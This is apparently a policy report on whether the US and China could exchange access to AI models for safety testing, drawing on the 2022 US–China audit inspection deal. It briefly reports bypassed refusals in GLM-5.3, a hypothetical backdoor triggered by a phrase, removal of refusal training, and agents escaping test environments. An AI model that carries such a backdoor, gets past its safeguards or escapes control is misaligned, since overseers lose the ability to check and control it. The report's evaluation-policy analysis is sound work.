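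GLM-5.3's refusals seem easy to bypass, even without changing the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and promotes its own safeguards, but anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment.

### What the weights don't reveal

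**Unreleased models.** Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its *GLM-5.3* model page attributes every improvement to further training. That training more than doubled the scores on exploitation benchmarks in about two months. Even a government that had studied GLM-5.2 thoroughly could not have measured the change until Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

Z.ai also writes that GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected during this training. Checkpoints saved along the way would show when the ability appeared and whether there were warning signs, but the public has only the finished model.

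DeepSeek has said that it trained one base model on web pages and e-books and that it licenses some data from other companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page lists that model's training data as undisclosed. Without training-data records, outsiders can't settle some serious accusations. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

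Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, published no results of its own on the model's cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI could run its own tests in these areas, but it couldn't learn from them what Z.ai knew before the release.

A company can add filters to its app or API that don't come with the model's weights. CAISI warns that tests of those services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The 94% figure for R1-0528 therefore describes the model as a business might run it on its own computers, and DeepSeek's chatbot may have behaved differently.

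The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. For example, a model could write sound code unless the prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers who have the weights can search for such a trigger, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Did the tests serve American industry?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the 2025 evaluation as a commercial victory. He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The researchers, however, cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

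CAISI's stated purpose covers both safety and competition. President Trump's AI Action Plan calls for it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and its tasks include assessing the security risks of "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. NIST has since renamed the center, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same tasks and adds helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

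No official Chinese government response to any of these tests is publicly known. Unofficial commentators have criticized American risk findings in general. The Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng (文化纵横, 2026) published a translation of an American think-tank report that called for the Commerce Department to assess major Chinese models within 72 hours of release. In its introduction, the journal argued that the "security threats" in such reports are ultimately used to lobby for suppressing China.

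CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, criticized CAISI's cost comparison, in which CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. The site objected that the comparison used API prices, although users can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, and that DeepSeek had just released newer models at less than half the price. The objection about API prices is partly fair, but running a large model privately also costs money.

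The measurements are hard to dismiss as propaganda because the later assessments include results that favor Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 8.34 points to 5.22. The political purpose is clearer in which countries' models CAISI singles out and how officials announce the results. That purpose could still matter to a Chinese developer deciding whether to cooperate, because even accurate results can help Washington argue for a ban.

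### If Chinese developers stop publishing weights

As of December 2026, most leading Chinese developers still publish the weights of strong models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have done so this year, while Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more cautiously than usual. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Selected security partners tested it during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

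The practice could also change for reasons other than safety. The House Homeland Security Committee considers open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and thinks the "monetization phase has begun". A company that wants to charge for its best model has a reason to keep the weights private. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change the rules as Chinese models approached the frontier. The October draft instead proposed easy terms for open releases, but it isn't final, and a cyber incident worse than any so far could change officials' minds.

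If the leading developers closed their models, CAISI could keep testing the versions it already had, but these would soon be out of date. For newer models it would depend on public APIs, as it apparently did with Kimi K3. The developer could see CAISI's questions, change the model during a test or close CAISI's account. CAISI couldn't remove the refusal training or examine the model's internal activity without the developer's cooperation, and the developer might then need approval from Beijing.

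## The 2022 agreement that let US inspectors examine Chinese audit papers

China has let a foreign regulator see audit papers that it had long withheld on secrecy grounds. For more than a decade, American inspectors couldn't properly examine the work of Chinese firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In August 2022 China agreed to give them access, and by December they reported that they had seen everything they asked for.

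### Why the papers stayed in China

Audit working papers are the records accountants keep of what they checked and why they accepted a company's figures. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company listed in the United States must use an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee auditors. The PCAOB must inspect these auditors wherever they are based, and does so in more than 50 jurisdictions.

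Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, traces the conflict over US audit inspections to confidentiality rules that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued in 2009. Under these rules, a foreign regulator needed Chinese approval to inspect in mainland China, and then had to either let Chinese regulators lead the inspection or rely on their results.

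Legislators put a similar restriction into the Securities Law when they revised it in December 2019. Article 177 lets the CSRC arrange to cooperate with foreign securities regulators, but bars those regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China. It also forbids anyone to send documents about securities business out of China without the CSRC's consent. Article 36 of the Data Security Law added a second approval requirement in 2021.

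Two attempts at compromise failed. A 2013 memorandum dealt mainly with exchanging information for enforcement cases and left routine inspections unresolved. In 2016 the two sides tried a pilot inspection of one mainland accounting firm. According to Lee, the PCAOB couldn't finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, saying the material contained sensitive information or state secrets.

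Chinese officials denied refusing access. Caixin Global's *China urges frank dialogue on cross border audit reviews* (2020) reports that Yi Huiman, then head of the CSRC, said in June 2020 that China had never banned companies from giving audit papers to foreign regulators. The CSRC added that it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019. Yi was right that the law didn't ban transfers outright, but it did require consent. The PCAOB wanted to choose the files itself and read them in full, and China hadn't yet consented to that.

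### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became US law on 18 December 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government's position prevented it from fully inspecting a company's auditor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to ban trading in that company's shares. The count began with 2021, so the first bans could have come in 2024.

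In December 2021 the PCAOB made its first such finding about mainland China and Hong Kong. It counted 15 affected audit firms, which over 13 months had signed reports for 191 public companies together worth about $1.9 trillion. Share prices then fell, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) put the value of some 200 Chinese companies on US exchanges at about $1.3 trillion in September 2022, or 2.5% of the American market. By November the SEC had formally listed 165 companies as completing the first of their three years.

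Congress was also considering a bill to shorten the countdown to two years, which would have brought the first bans forward to 2023.

Beijing began to cooperate before it signed the agreement. The PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong audit firms in March 2022, and the CSRC started helping with the document requests in April. That month the CSRC also published draft confidentiality rules that dropped the requirement for Chinese regulators to lead inspections. In August, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec and the insurer China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Lee interprets the departures as a likely signal that the Chinese government put data security ahead of American capital for companies like these.

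### What the two sides agreed

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* adds that two further protocols came with it, one on inspections and one on investigations. None of the texts is public, reportedly because China asked for secrecy. The two governments described the terms separately, with different emphases:

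| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the files | The PCAOB alone picks the audit firms, the audits and the possible violations to examine | The two sides communicate fully when planning inspections |
| Reading the papers | Inspectors see complete papers with nothing blacked out, and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and hand them over, under Chinese data laws |
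| Interviewing staff | Inspectors have direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese regulators take part in the interviews and assist |
| Using the results | The PCAOB may pass information to the SEC, including for civil enforcement | The inspections concern the auditors and not the listed companies |

The agreement set a special procedure for the most sensitive papers. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) explains that inspectors would view "restricted data", such as personal information, without routinely taking copies, but could keep such data if they needed it to support a finding. The American side could also make its own transcripts of witness testimony.

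These accounts can be reconciled because US inspectors controlled what they saw, even though Chinese authorities controlled how it reached them. A Chinese official could sit in on an interview but could not decide who answered or what the inspectors asked. The Congressional Research Service still worried that Chinese authorities could use their control over how inspectors received information to slow the process or withhold material, which was a reasonable fear before the first inspection.

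A CSRC official presented the deal as reciprocal, saying that each side could inspect relevant firms in the other's country (CGTN, 2022). This was a small concession for Washington, since hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed three weeks longer, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB gives China a passing grade on inspection access*. It inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

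According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), inspectors tested China's promises by deliberately selecting types of audit that Chinese authorities had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits and added three during the inspection, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. The Chinese side therefore couldn't prepare a fixed set of files in advance.

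The inspectors read thousands of pages on site. They also asked for documents to take away, one batch halfway through and another at the end, and Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The PCAOB had given the CSRC a list of witnesses for the separate investigations four days before the agreement, and the PCAOB finished taking their testimony on 11 November as planned. The South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

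On 15 December the PCAOB found that it had been able to inspect and investigate completely, and withdrew its 2021 findings, which reset the delisting countdown. Two weeks later Congress shortened the countdown to two years, so any new obstruction would threaten Chinese companies with delisting sooner.

The CSRC's statement on the result, published in translation as Futu's *A spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission answers reporters*, stressed procedure. It said that the two sides had coordinated their plans and that the US side had received the papers through Chinese regulators. The PCAOB doesn't dispute that the papers came this way, and claims that nothing was missing from them.

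### The 2023 rules and what followed

China changed its confidentiality rules after the first inspection ended. The CSRC, the Ministry of Finance and the national secrecy and archives administrations issued the new version in February 2023, and it took effect on 31 March. The rules no longer require inspections to be Chinese-led, but foreign regulators must work through a cross-border cooperation mechanism. Companies and auditors still need Chinese approval before they cooperate with a foreign inspection.

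Until then, the 2009 rules had restricted foreign inspections in mainland China. Inspecting the papers in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own legal system, probably helped the two sides avoid a direct conflict with those rules. The data rules still applied because they treat Hong Kong as outside the mainland.

The 2023 rules also make the audited company responsible for much of the secrecy screening. Before it gives its auditor anything containing state secrets or the work secrets of government bodies, it must get approval from the responsible authority and report to the secrecy administration. It must also tell the auditor in writing how it has handled sensitive material. If companies follow these rules, secrets rarely reach the working papers, and China can hand over the papers without redactions. A CSRC official said in 2022 that audit papers generally don't contain state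 secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons the Chinese side gave for withholding papers in 2016.

The access led to findings and penalties. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had inspected. That November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers on internal training tests. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong firm in July 2025 over audit work for three companies, including the coffee chain Luckin.

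American confidence in the deal has since weakened. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee in February that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Atkins questioned whether competent auditors working by American rules had "robust" access. The PCAOB isn't publicly known to have found any obstruction. Its enforcement has slowed in general, not only towards China. A July 2026 order against a Hong Kong firm was the first new sanction of any kind on its website since January, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (2026).

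In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board since the agreement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he watched PCAOB staff carry out an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. In 2022, China had sent the audit papers to Hong Kong for inspection. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the deal.

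### How far the comparison with AI holds

A Chinese developer's full test reports are the closest AI equivalent of audit papers. Both record how someone checked a claim, so an outsider can judge how well it was checked. The methods that worked for audits could also work for test reports. A Chinese agency could pass the documents on, and inspectors could read them at an agreed site and view the most sensitive parts without taking copies.

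Any developer dealing with CAISI would worry that the results might reach an enforcement agency. The agreement is also encouraging on this point, because Beijing accepted that the PCAOB may share its audit findings with the SEC. But Beijing accepted this in a negotiated agreement, and an individual developer could not assume it would be as tolerant.

The comparison is much weaker for model weights. A tester who keeps the weights has the technology itself, whereas an audit paper only shows an inspector one company's accounts for a past year. The October 2026 draft would add the largest AI models to China's technology export catalogue, which doesn't include audit papers. Using Hong Kong made the audit deal easier, but it might make a model test harder because sending weights to a computer there could require an export licence.

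A similar agreement for AI models would also need approval from more agencies. Article 177 names the CSRC as the authority that can consent, and the CSRC already supervised the relevant market. No single Chinese agency has that position for AI models.

The PCAOB had two further advantages that CAISI lacks. Most other countries already accepted its inspections, so China was under some pressure to conform, whereas developers have no comparable duty to let foreign governments test their models. The PCAOB could also rely on the delisting act. No US law now bars a Chinese developer from the American market for refusing a CAISI test, or sets a deadline after which its users or investors would have to leave.

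The European Commission's power to order a model off the market comes closer to the threat of delisting, but it is a weaker threat to the many Chinese developers whose weights are already public.

### Whether the law gave way to politics

The audit case can support the view that Chinese authorities will allow access despite legal restrictions when the political interest is strong enough. Neither Article 177 nor the Data Security Law changed between December 2021, when the PCAOB determined that its access was blocked, and December 2022, when it determined that its access was complete. But refusing had become riskier because the deadline for delisting was much closer. The PCAOB credits the delisting act with giving it the leverage to secure access, and the Congressional Research Service also thinks the act probably prompted the agreement. The PCAOB has an interest in praising the law that strengthened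 it, but the timing supports its account.

The objection is that the agreement didn't require anyone to break or ignore a law. Article 177 had always allowed transfers with consent, and Chinese officials gave it. They handled the transfers themselves, as the statute required, and rewrote the one set of rules that clearly conflicted with the agreement. The five state-owned companies delisted from New York, so US inspectors could not examine their future audits. On this reading, Beijing used discretion it already had and gave up less than "complete access" suggests.

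The objection is right about the form of the decision but doesn't explain why consent took more than a decade. If officials can treat the same kind of paper as too secret to show in 2016 and fit to hand over unredacted in 2022, a refusal on secrecy grounds is poor evidence of what they would allow if offered more or threatened with worse. For AI, this matters most where the law requires approval, as it would for exporting the weights of a large model trained on ordinary data. The audit agreement is weaker evidence about outright bans, such as the one the draft proposes for models trained on core data, because Article 177 already gave officials the power to consent.

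## What Beijing and Washington have said and done about access to each other's models

American inspectors asked China for the same audit papers for more than a decade, but there is no public record of a comparable request for AI models. Chinese officials aren't publicly known to have offered or refused a foreign government a test of an unreleased Chinese model, and Washington isn't publicly known to have offered Beijing a test of an American one. The two governments have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents.

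### Beijing's position on testing

China has supported AI testing in general terms since at least October 2023, when Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls for a testing system based on how risky an AI system is, but does not specify who would do the testing. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries that hold back AI development elsewhere.

A month later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most capable models. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and leading developers, which didn't include China, backed government testing of new models before release. China also didn't join the network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024, whose members have run joint tests. Beijing has therefore had few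 occasions to accept or refuse foreign testing.

China has put more effort into a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its stated aims are to promote joint innovation, help poorer countries use AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards. Work on standards could extend to test methods, but the aims don't include members examining each other's models. MOFCOM has promised members easier technology exports, which the United States would have to join to receive.

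Answering press questions about the October 2026 draft, a MOFCOM spokesperson supported AI dialogue with all countries on the basis of mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit. The wording is standard in Chinese diplomacy, but if CAISI examined an unreleased DeepSeek model, Chinese officials could cite "equality" to ask that a Chinese institute examine one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Xi said something similar when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but didn't mention testing.

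Hu Naying's call for joint evaluations with other countries remains the clearest Chinese support for the idea. Hu's institute, CAICT, would be a natural partner for CAISI, but a test might need approval from ministries, and CAICT can't make commitments on their behalf.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

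The talks resumed in September 2026, with more senior people in charge:

| Date in 2026 | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| September, New York | Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | First AI dialogue of the new series, held within the eighth round of trade talks |
| 23–25 September, Washington | Xi and Trump | Agreement on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
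| 19 November, Shenzhen | Xi and Trump | Agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Mid-December, Miami | Xi and Trump, at the G20 summit | Meeting still to come |

Vice-Premier He and Bessent led the New York discussion for their countries, according to China's state broadcaster. This partly answers the Asia Society's objection that the Chinese foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the agencies that manage the AI industry, because a vice-premier outranks the heads of both MOFCOM and the CAC. If the two sides ever agreed on a model test, He would be much better placed than Yang to get the necessary approvals.

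The arrangement also ties AI to the rest of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China will handle follow-up work through the same trade mechanism that deals with tariffs and investment. Officials could trade progress on testing for concessions on those subjects, as they did with TikTok's algorithm, but a tariff dispute could stop the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

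#### The incident channel

The two governments described their September agreement in nearly identical words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government referred to an AI dialogue. Both texts limit the dialogue to an exchange of views on risks and benefits and add a communication channel for incidents, but neither mentions access to models.

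According to Sing Tao Daily, Bessent had earlier described the channel as an emergency hotline and cited AI agents escaping control as one of the risks the two sides wanted to discuss. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found nothing in public statements about who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

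The Chinese side seems to have wanted firmer rules. In Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the state media account cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggests three subjects:

- how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control;
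- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it doesn't;
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI governance and let more countries be heard.

None of these would require either side to give the other access to a model. But an incident report could contain much of the same information as a test report. If an unreleased Chinese agent broke out of its test environment, American officials would want to know what it could do, how it got out and whether other models could do the same. The answers might include important data or, if a state laboratory had built the agent, state secrets. The Chinese government would need rules for clearing such material within hours, but the existing procedures take weeks. If it wrote such rules, it could adapt them for sharing test results.

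#### What Bessent expected and what Shenzhen produced

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent went further than the September texts. He said in a speech in New York that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest any senior official is known to have come to discussing mutual testing. But Bessent was talking about methods, and two governments can compare how they test for cyber attack skills without either seeing the other's models.

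Accounts differ on what the leaders then agreed. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and called this one of the trip's main achievements. That would be broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua reported that Xi called for human control of AI in general, but its account doesn't mention a military agreement. It says the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could later include AI.

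Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile. During the Shenzhen talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He may have meant the military principle or the incident channel. Neither government is known to have released a joint text on safety rules or any result from the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected.

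### What American law and policy would allow in return

If Beijing asks for equal treatment, Washington has to consider what it could let Chinese testers see. No single American law decides this either.

The Commerce Department barred foreign use of two Anthropic models in June 2026 and later withdrew the order. While the ban lasted, Anthropic couldn't have let a Chinese laboratory query either model, even for a safety test. A developer planning a joint test would still have to allow for the chance of another order before the test ended.

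The department has also tried to control weights. In January 2025, under Biden, it issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. MOFCOM's October 2026 draft uses the same number as one of its thresholds. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the American rule. Other export controls remain, including a 2022 requirement for a licence to send certain hacking tools, or the technology for developing them, to Chinese government users. That requirement could cover an American cyber test harness, just as MOFCOM's draft could cover a Chinese one.

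#### The rule on bulk personal data

A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts transactions that give China, or people and companies tied to it, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The thresholds count the people whose data changes hands over 12 months:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
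| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |

The rule forbids some transactions, such as selling this data to a Chinese company. It allows others, such as contracts that give a Chinese supplier access to the data, only if they meet security conditions. If an American developer paid a Chinese company to evaluate its chatbot and gave the company conversations in which 20,000 Americans described their illnesses, the contract would have to meet those conditions. They are designed to keep the supplier from seeing usable data, so the evaluation would be pointless.

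The rule also covers anonymised data, so removing names wouldn't help. This makes it stricter than Chinese law, which doesn't treat properly anonymised data as personal information. But the rule exempts the US government's official business, so it should leave CAISI more freedom than a developer acting alone. Testers also seldom need real conversations. They can write their own prompts, which would contain no Americans' data and so raise no problem under the rule.

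#### Developers' own bans

The leading American developers don't offer their models in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China. It argued that such companies could be forced to share data with intelligence services. Article 35 of China's Data Security Law gives that argument some support, because it requires companies to cooperate when state security agencies need data.

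These are company policies, so a developer could make an exception for an official test without a change in the law. It would still have commercial reasons to refuse. Chinese testers would collect many thousands of answers, which someone could use to train a rival model. American developers have accused Chinese ones of doing this with ordinary accounts. A contract could forbid such training, but an American court would have trouble enforcing it against a Chinese state institute.

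Chinese institutes already test American models to some extent. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's published risk tests include foreign models, and anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss. These institutes have roughly the same access to American models as CAISI has to Chinese ones. Each country can examine what the other has made public, but not its unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

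### Could CAISI pass its results to China?

Chinese officials would find CAISI's unpublished results on American models very useful. CAISI has them only because developers agreed to provide access. The first agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, study major new models before and after release.

Those agreements led the American institute and its British counterpart to jointly test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, and to publish the results. Testing by a foreign state is therefore possible in principle, but in this case the developers had consented, Britain is a close ally, and the British institute had its own relationship with both companies.

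The full agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't check their terms on third countries. But the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority. That information would probably include an unreleased model's weaknesses and the techniques that got past its safeguards. CAISI's newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Classified results would need separate clearance before any foreign government could see them, which Washington almost certainly wouldn't grant for Beijing.

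CAISI has more freedom with its own material. It could give Chinese officials the test questions it wrote and its method for comparing models, as long as they weren't classified or subject to export controls. It could also share a summary of a developer's results if the developer agreed. But the voluntary system depends on developers trusting CAISI, and some might stop offering unreleased models if they thought the results could reach Beijing.

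### What specialists expect

Specialists commenting on the talks have mostly discussed whether the two governments can cooperate at all. Few have said publicly whether Beijing would let foreigners examine a model.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than contentious issues such as AI and chip export controls. He thought both sides might start with something easy to show results and build trust. By that reasoning, they would take up access to models late, if at all.

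Events around the Shenzhen meeting support Chen's caution. That week the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent then described American leadership in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official asked to approve a CAISI test could reasonably expect Washington to use bad results against the developer.

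Nigel Cory found that the CAC has no known direct dealings with any US agency, which is a more institutional reason for doubt. His evidence predates the September agreement, which created a route through He Lifeng, but the CAC would still have to approve exports of important data.

Yuyuan Tantian is more hopeful. After speaking to people on both sides, it concluded that cooperation looked more likely than a few months earlier and that both governments were willing. As a state media account, it has reason to present China as the willing partner. One of its American sources, California state senator Jerry McNerney, expected federal cooperation to be slow and suggested that California could go first, building trust and a framework that others might copy. California can require developers to disclose safety information, which Chinese officials could then read, but it can't give them access to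 a model that federal export controls restrict.

Some leading scientists in both countries want governments to go much further. After a meeting in Venice in September 2024, a group including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. The group did not predict that Beijing would agree. But the research could eventually let a government check a claim about a model without holding a copy of it, which would address one of Beijing's likely objections.

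## Which kinds of access could be exchanged

China and the United States could probably exchange some test results under their current laws. They are very unlikely to exchange the weights of unreleased models, which both governments and the developers have strong reasons to protect. The prospects for test questions, API access and inspections depend on the content and on who is asking.

The table assumes that CAISI is testing the model of a private Chinese developer that trained it without core data and hasn't published the weights. No decision by Beijing on such a case is publicly known, so the prospects are judgements based on the law and on how officials handled TikTok, Manus and the audit papers.

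| Kind of access | Who in China would have to agree | Prospect | What the American side could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Usually nobody | Very good | American developers' published scores |
| Full test reports | The industry ministry, if CAISI counts as a law enforcement body; the CAC for important data | Fair, if the developer removes sensitive parts | A similar report, if an American developer consents |
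| Test questions | The CAC for important data; MOFCOM for listed technology | Good for ordinary questions, poor for hazardous ones | CAISI's unclassified questions |
| API access to a released model | Usually nobody | Very good | An exception to American developers' bans on users in China |
| Pre-release access through an API | No clear legal requirement; in practice the CAC and probably national leaders | Poor without a political agreement | The same access, if a developer and the Commerce Department allow it |
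| Safeguards-off access through an API | MOFCOM, at least in practice | Poor | Methods for testing safeguards |
| Inspection in China | MOFCOM, the CAC or the secrecy administration, depending on what inspectors see | Fair for documents under a formal agreement, poor for the model itself | A supervised reading of an American developer's documents |
| Weights held abroad | MOFCOM and the science ministry, if the October draft takes effect | Very poor | Weights that American developers have already published |

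### Scores, reports and questions

Published scores could be exchanged with almost no negotiation, but they are worth little in a trade because each side already has them. A full report is worth more. If the developer removed personal details, undisclosed software flaws and hazardous biological information, the CAC would probably have nothing to assess. The industry ministry could then settle the doubt about Article 36 of the Data Security Law by approving the exchange.

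CAISI couldn't promise an equal report in return, because it got its unpublished results from American developers in confidence. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) examines this problem in a network of safety institutes that doesn't include China. It concludes that sharing detailed results would build trust between institutes but could damage their relations with developers, though less so if the institutes waited until after a model's release. CAISI would therefore do best to offer results on models already released.

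Test questions are a promising area for rivals to cooperate on, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), because evaluations mostly measure a system and don't improve it. Rivals could work on making tests more reliable without revealing sensitive knowledge about weapons or hacking. Test questions are also the easiest material to share under Chinese law.

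But questions lose value once the other side's developers can train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of training on leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Each government would want to share questions it could do without. According to Asia Society, a June 2026 executive order created a classified benchmark for the most sensitive US cyber tests, so Washington couldn't share those.

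Specialists disagree about which AI risks the United States and China should discuss first. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recommends leaving out national security and discussing the safety of commercial products. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would include cyber attacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Asia Society thinks those weapons may be the easiest early subject, because neither government wants the knowledge to reach third parties. But Chinese rules on data, secrecy and exports are strictest for this material, so the two governments could compare ways of testing for weapons knowledge long before they could exchange the test questions.

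### API access, inspections and weights

Chinese developers already sell API access abroad, and according to MOFCOM's answers to the press about the October draft, the proposed controls on restricted models would not cover that access. American developers block users in mainland China, so Beijing could fairly ask for an exception for a Chinese testing institute. Washington would give up little by agreeing if the model were already available to the public in other countries.

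Pre-release access is harder to obtain, even though the weights would stay in China. An official who let CAISI test a model before the CAC had reviewed it would take the blame if the results hurt the company. The American side would have similar difficulty. The June order encourages American developers to give their own government up to 30 days with a model before release, but that time is for classified testing, which Chinese officials couldn't join, so a developer would have to arrange a separate test for them.

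Approval for access to a model with its safeguards off is even less likely, because the model might produce working malware or instructions for a weapon. The United States also needs this access less when the weights are public, because CAISI can remove the refusal training on its own. For a closed model, the two sides could instead compare how they test safeguards.

An inspection could range from reading documents to examining a running model. The audit agreement shows that Beijing can let foreign officials read complete files under Chinese supervision. Beijing would be much more reluctant to let them record a model's internal activity or retrain the model, because they could learn how to build a similar one.

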